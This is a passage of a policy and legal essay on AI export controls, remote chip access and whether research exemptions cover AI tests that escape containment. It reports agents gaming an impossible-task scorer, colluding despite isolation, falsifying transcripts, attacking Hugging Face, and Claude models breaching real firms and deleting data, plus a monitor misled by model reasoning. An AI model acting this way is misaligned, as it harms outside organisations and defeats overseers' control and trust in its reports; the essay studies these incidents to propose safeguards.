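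Commerce withdrew the directive a week after the suit. That probably left little for a court to remedy in Legion's case, much as Ron Fouchier's licence ended the Dutch dispute over exporting a scientific paper. The government could therefore use the same theory against another company, since no ruling prevents it. That company would face the same choice between obeying at once and risking penalties while it waited for a judge.

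### The remote access bill and the November rule

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use, since the House would otherwise have had little need for it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power they believe an agency already has.

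If the bill became law, it would cover remote access only to technology that the government controls. Officials would still need a valid control on an AI model itself for the bill to cover remote access to it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in effect three days later, covers computing power, not AI models. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been able to rent them in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. An exporter now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

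Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so the threshold is equivalent to

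12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips.

At the rate used earlier (1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour per chip), 760 chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ operations at which Anthropic wants regulation of large developers to begin. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for smaller projects, but it would struggle to train a leading model at one site without crossing the rule's threshold. The rule also adds up the computing power of linked data centres that work as a single unit, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a job between them.

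A data centre may need a licence even after its chips have arrived, if it begins with local customers and later rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat.

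Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing but does not completely overturn it. The rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips and what the data centre does with them, and does not define receiving an answer from Fable as receiving an export of Fable.

Very heavy use of a model could still be a difficult case, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power and the bureau wants to limit chips used for running advanced models as well as training them. Suppose a Malaysian data centre uses thousands of advanced chips to answer prompts from a single Chinese company. Officials might argue that the company has indirect access to the chips, even though it doesn't choose what program they run. The data centre could reply that it sells answers, not computing power. One person asking a chatbot for help would not raise this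 question.

The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the entry for model weights. The government therefore tightened control over foreigners' remote use of chips while removing its only general control on the weights of unpublished models. It can still send another company an "is informed" letter about a particular model, but businesses have no published standard for when to expect one.

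### What users lose when a hosted model goes dark

The June directive applied a rule about transferring technology to stop people from using it. A Canadian programmer at Legion lost access to Fable overnight because the government said it was preventing the transfer of a technology, although the programmer had never had the model's weights and did not need them to use it.

Restricting use can also restrict knowledge. A researcher in London can find out whether Fable will help with a cyberattack only by sending it prompts and studying the answers. Without access, the researcher can no longer check what Anthropic or the American government says about the model. A student who asks Fable to explain a mathematical proof also loses a source of information, even if the government regards the service as a tool.

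The law can let people read a chemistry paper and still punish them for making a poison. With a hosted model, people may learn and act through the same account, so closing it stops both. A provider can make finer distinctions by refusing certain requests or giving trusted researchers wider access, but this depends on how well its filters and identity checks work. In June the government did not trust the filters, and Anthropic could not rely on the identity checks.

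The government can stop a hosted model everywhere with one order, which makes its power useful against a dangerous service in an emergency but also easy to misuse. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Amodei had himself called for a power to block dangerous models two days before the letter arrived.

If Legion had found a good enough open-weight model, a similar letter to the model's developer would not have stopped Legion from running its own copy. Businesses that remember June may therefore take open weights more seriously, even when a hosted model performs better.

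## Whether research exemptions hold when tests act on the outside world

The June directive concerned models that Anthropic had already released. Scientists have usually been able to build and test things before release without asking permission. American policy has left most federally funded fundamental research unrestricted since NSDD-189 in 1985, and the European Union's AI Act exempts most research and testing. One justification is that an experiment rarely affects anyone outside the laboratory. Between July and September 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

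### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly imposes duties on companies that put a product on the market, as EU rules on toys and machinery do. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that a developer builds and uses with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but with a limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion" (Mishcon, *Article 2*).

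Article 2(6) probably covers very little of what AI companies do. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the word "sole" rules out any model with a second purpose. A university could rely on Article 2(6) for a model it built only to study how neural networks learn, but a company could not for a commercial model that also helps develop its next model. Companies therefore depend mainly on Article 2(8), which protects product research only until the product is on the market or in service.

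The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial that a developer runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. For example, a company might try out recruitment software on real applicants. Because the Act classes such software as high-risk, the company would need a plan describing the trial's aims, methods, duration and monitoring, according to Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*.

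The Act also gives some developers of open-source models lighter duties. Under Article 53, as adopted in 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

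These lighter duties no longer apply if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks. By the rule of thumb used earlier for SB 1047, Kimi K3 would cross the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than

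10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion fragments of text.

That is likely for such a large model. K3 might not qualify for the lighter duties anyway, because Moonshot's licence restricts large hosting companies.

The EU treats open-source models more strictly as they become more dangerous, but the research exemption in Article 2(8) covers tests however capable the model is.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

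On 8 July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on hacking exercises. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the collection, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly aimed to learn how the scorer worked, though some were looking for solutions. Agents joined even after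 recognising in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. METR believes OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

In small trials, about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained output that agents had deliberately falsified. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

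The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or a later break-in to its own systems. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also relied heavily on AI tools it called "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts.

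### Claude models on the real internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and gave a much less favourable account of the models' behaviour.

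All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, but that may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

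Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now thinks the models were also reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. It has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

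Such an incident seems unlikely in any single test. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so this rate is very rough. But at that rate, 100,000 similar tests would produce about four break-ins. Anthropic's later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds.

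Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### Whether an escape is still research

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). On this view, OpenAI was doing research when it started the agents, and their escape did not turn that research into a product launch.

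The limit on real-world testing does not clearly settle OpenAI's case. The test involved Hugging Face's real systems, but OpenAI had intended the agents to stay inside the laboratory and was not running a trial outside it to gather data. The rules for real-world tests also depend on planning, and a company cannot plan for an escape it does not expect. The limit fits the British institute's test better because the institute opened the connection on purpose, though EU law may not apply to a British government body.

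A third possibility is that the escape put a model into service. Pistillo explains that putting into service includes a provider's "own use in the Union" of an AI system for its intended purpose. That could cover a company whose engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model to write software. It fits agents that left a test against the company's wishes much less well, and Scannell called that reading "a bit of a stretch".

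The European Commission has not settled on one answer. In September it told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". In October an official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

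The comparison shows a weakness in the Commission's position. A virus laboratory must follow safety rules before anything leaks, but the Commission would apply the AI Act only after an escape, when it is too late for the company to assess the risk or secure the test.

The Commission has a better argument if a model later goes on sale. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission as saying that the duties for the most advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. If OpenAI sold the escaped model in Europe, the Commission could say that the company should already have been managing the model's risks in July. But a company could avoid this argument by never selling the model, even if it was the company's most dangerous one.

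It therefore matters which models took part. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the METR investigation, attributes most of the attack to an internal OpenAI model and roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion for pre-release testing would not cover its part of the attack.

### The Commission's questions

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

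*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January. The incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

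It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Soares reports that it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this achieves little when the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That would address the danger more directly, if the Act gives them authority over the test.

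The same uncertainty affects incident reports. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository. OpenAI did report another case, in which its agents occupied a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts. The Commission would not say when that report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but a developer that considers tests exempt may conclude it has nothing to report.

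### California's lawsuit and SB 53

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

This approach largely avoids the European dispute, because calling something research is not a general defence to causing harm. If a university's experiment explodes and breaks the neighbours' windows, the university cannot refuse to pay just because it was doing science. It is harder to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. That helps California if OpenAI's staff knew before July, but much less if they found out only while investigating the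 attack.

A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. Hacking laws usually apply only to people who knowingly enter a system without permission, so the nonprofit may struggle to win if nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack.

Lawsuits generally come after the harm, but California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, imposes duties in advance. Pistillo points out that it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. This requirement applies whether or not a model is on the market, which makes the law clearer than the AI Act on this point.

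The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on that scale. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those of the summer.

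One category in SB 53 comes closer, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that falsified their transcripts might fit, but OpenAI could point to the small scale of the falsification to argue otherwise. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish criticised. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that.

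SB 53 also depends heavily on what companies promise. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own safety framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. If a company writes a vague rule for its internal tests, it may be hard to hold the company to that rule.

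### What a narrower exemption would require

There are good reasons to keep an exemption for research. Developers need to find out what a model can do before deciding whether to release it, and tests of hacking ability often have to run without the usual safeguards. If every test brought all the duties of a commercial product, companies would have a reason to test less. Some of those duties, such as giving information to business customers, make no sense for a model that has no customers. Universities also need to be free to run studies of dangerous behaviour like Soligo and colleagues'.

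None of these reasons requires letting companies run dangerous tests without securing them. Pistillo finds a useful model in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which exempts scientific research from some of a manufacturer's duties if it is done "under controlled conditions" and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Under official guidance, researchers must have measures in place to minimise or control people's exposure and the risks to the environment.

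For AI, a requirement to contain tests would be more useful than a limit on their scale. A scale limit might have covered OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents, but each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single copy of Claude. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

A narrower version of Article 2(8) could keep the exemption for tests of models that can act on other computers, on these conditions:

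- Before the test, someone outside the team running it checks that the models cannot reach outside systems.
- The developer monitors the test and can stop it quickly.
- The developer reports any unauthorised access to an outside system within a few days, whether or not it plans to sell the model.
- It keeps the records and lets independent investigators examine serious incidents.

Isolation should come first because monitoring can fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but another new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led that monitor to treat the environment as simulated. METR has called for record-keeping and independent investigations, according to The Decoder. It also acknowledged that its own report on OpenAI might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. A fixed legal duty would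 reduce that problem because a company could not avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

Lawmakers would have to decide what happens when a careful developer's test escapes its isolated environment. If the exemption ended automatically, the company would learn afterwards that it should have been following rules it could no longer meet. If good intentions were enough to keep the exemption, the company would have little reason to check that the test was isolated. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raises a similar question about EU product liability law, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape. That seems fairer. A developer that had an outsider check its isolation could keep the exemption but still pay for the damage, while one that never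 checked could lose the exemption and face a fine.

A test that needs real internet access, like the British institute's, should require advance approval and a list of the systems the model may interact with. The government testing in the SAFE AI Act draft would go further. But most academic work would need very little extra supervision. A student using an offline computer to measure how often a small model gives bad medical advice already meets the most important condition.
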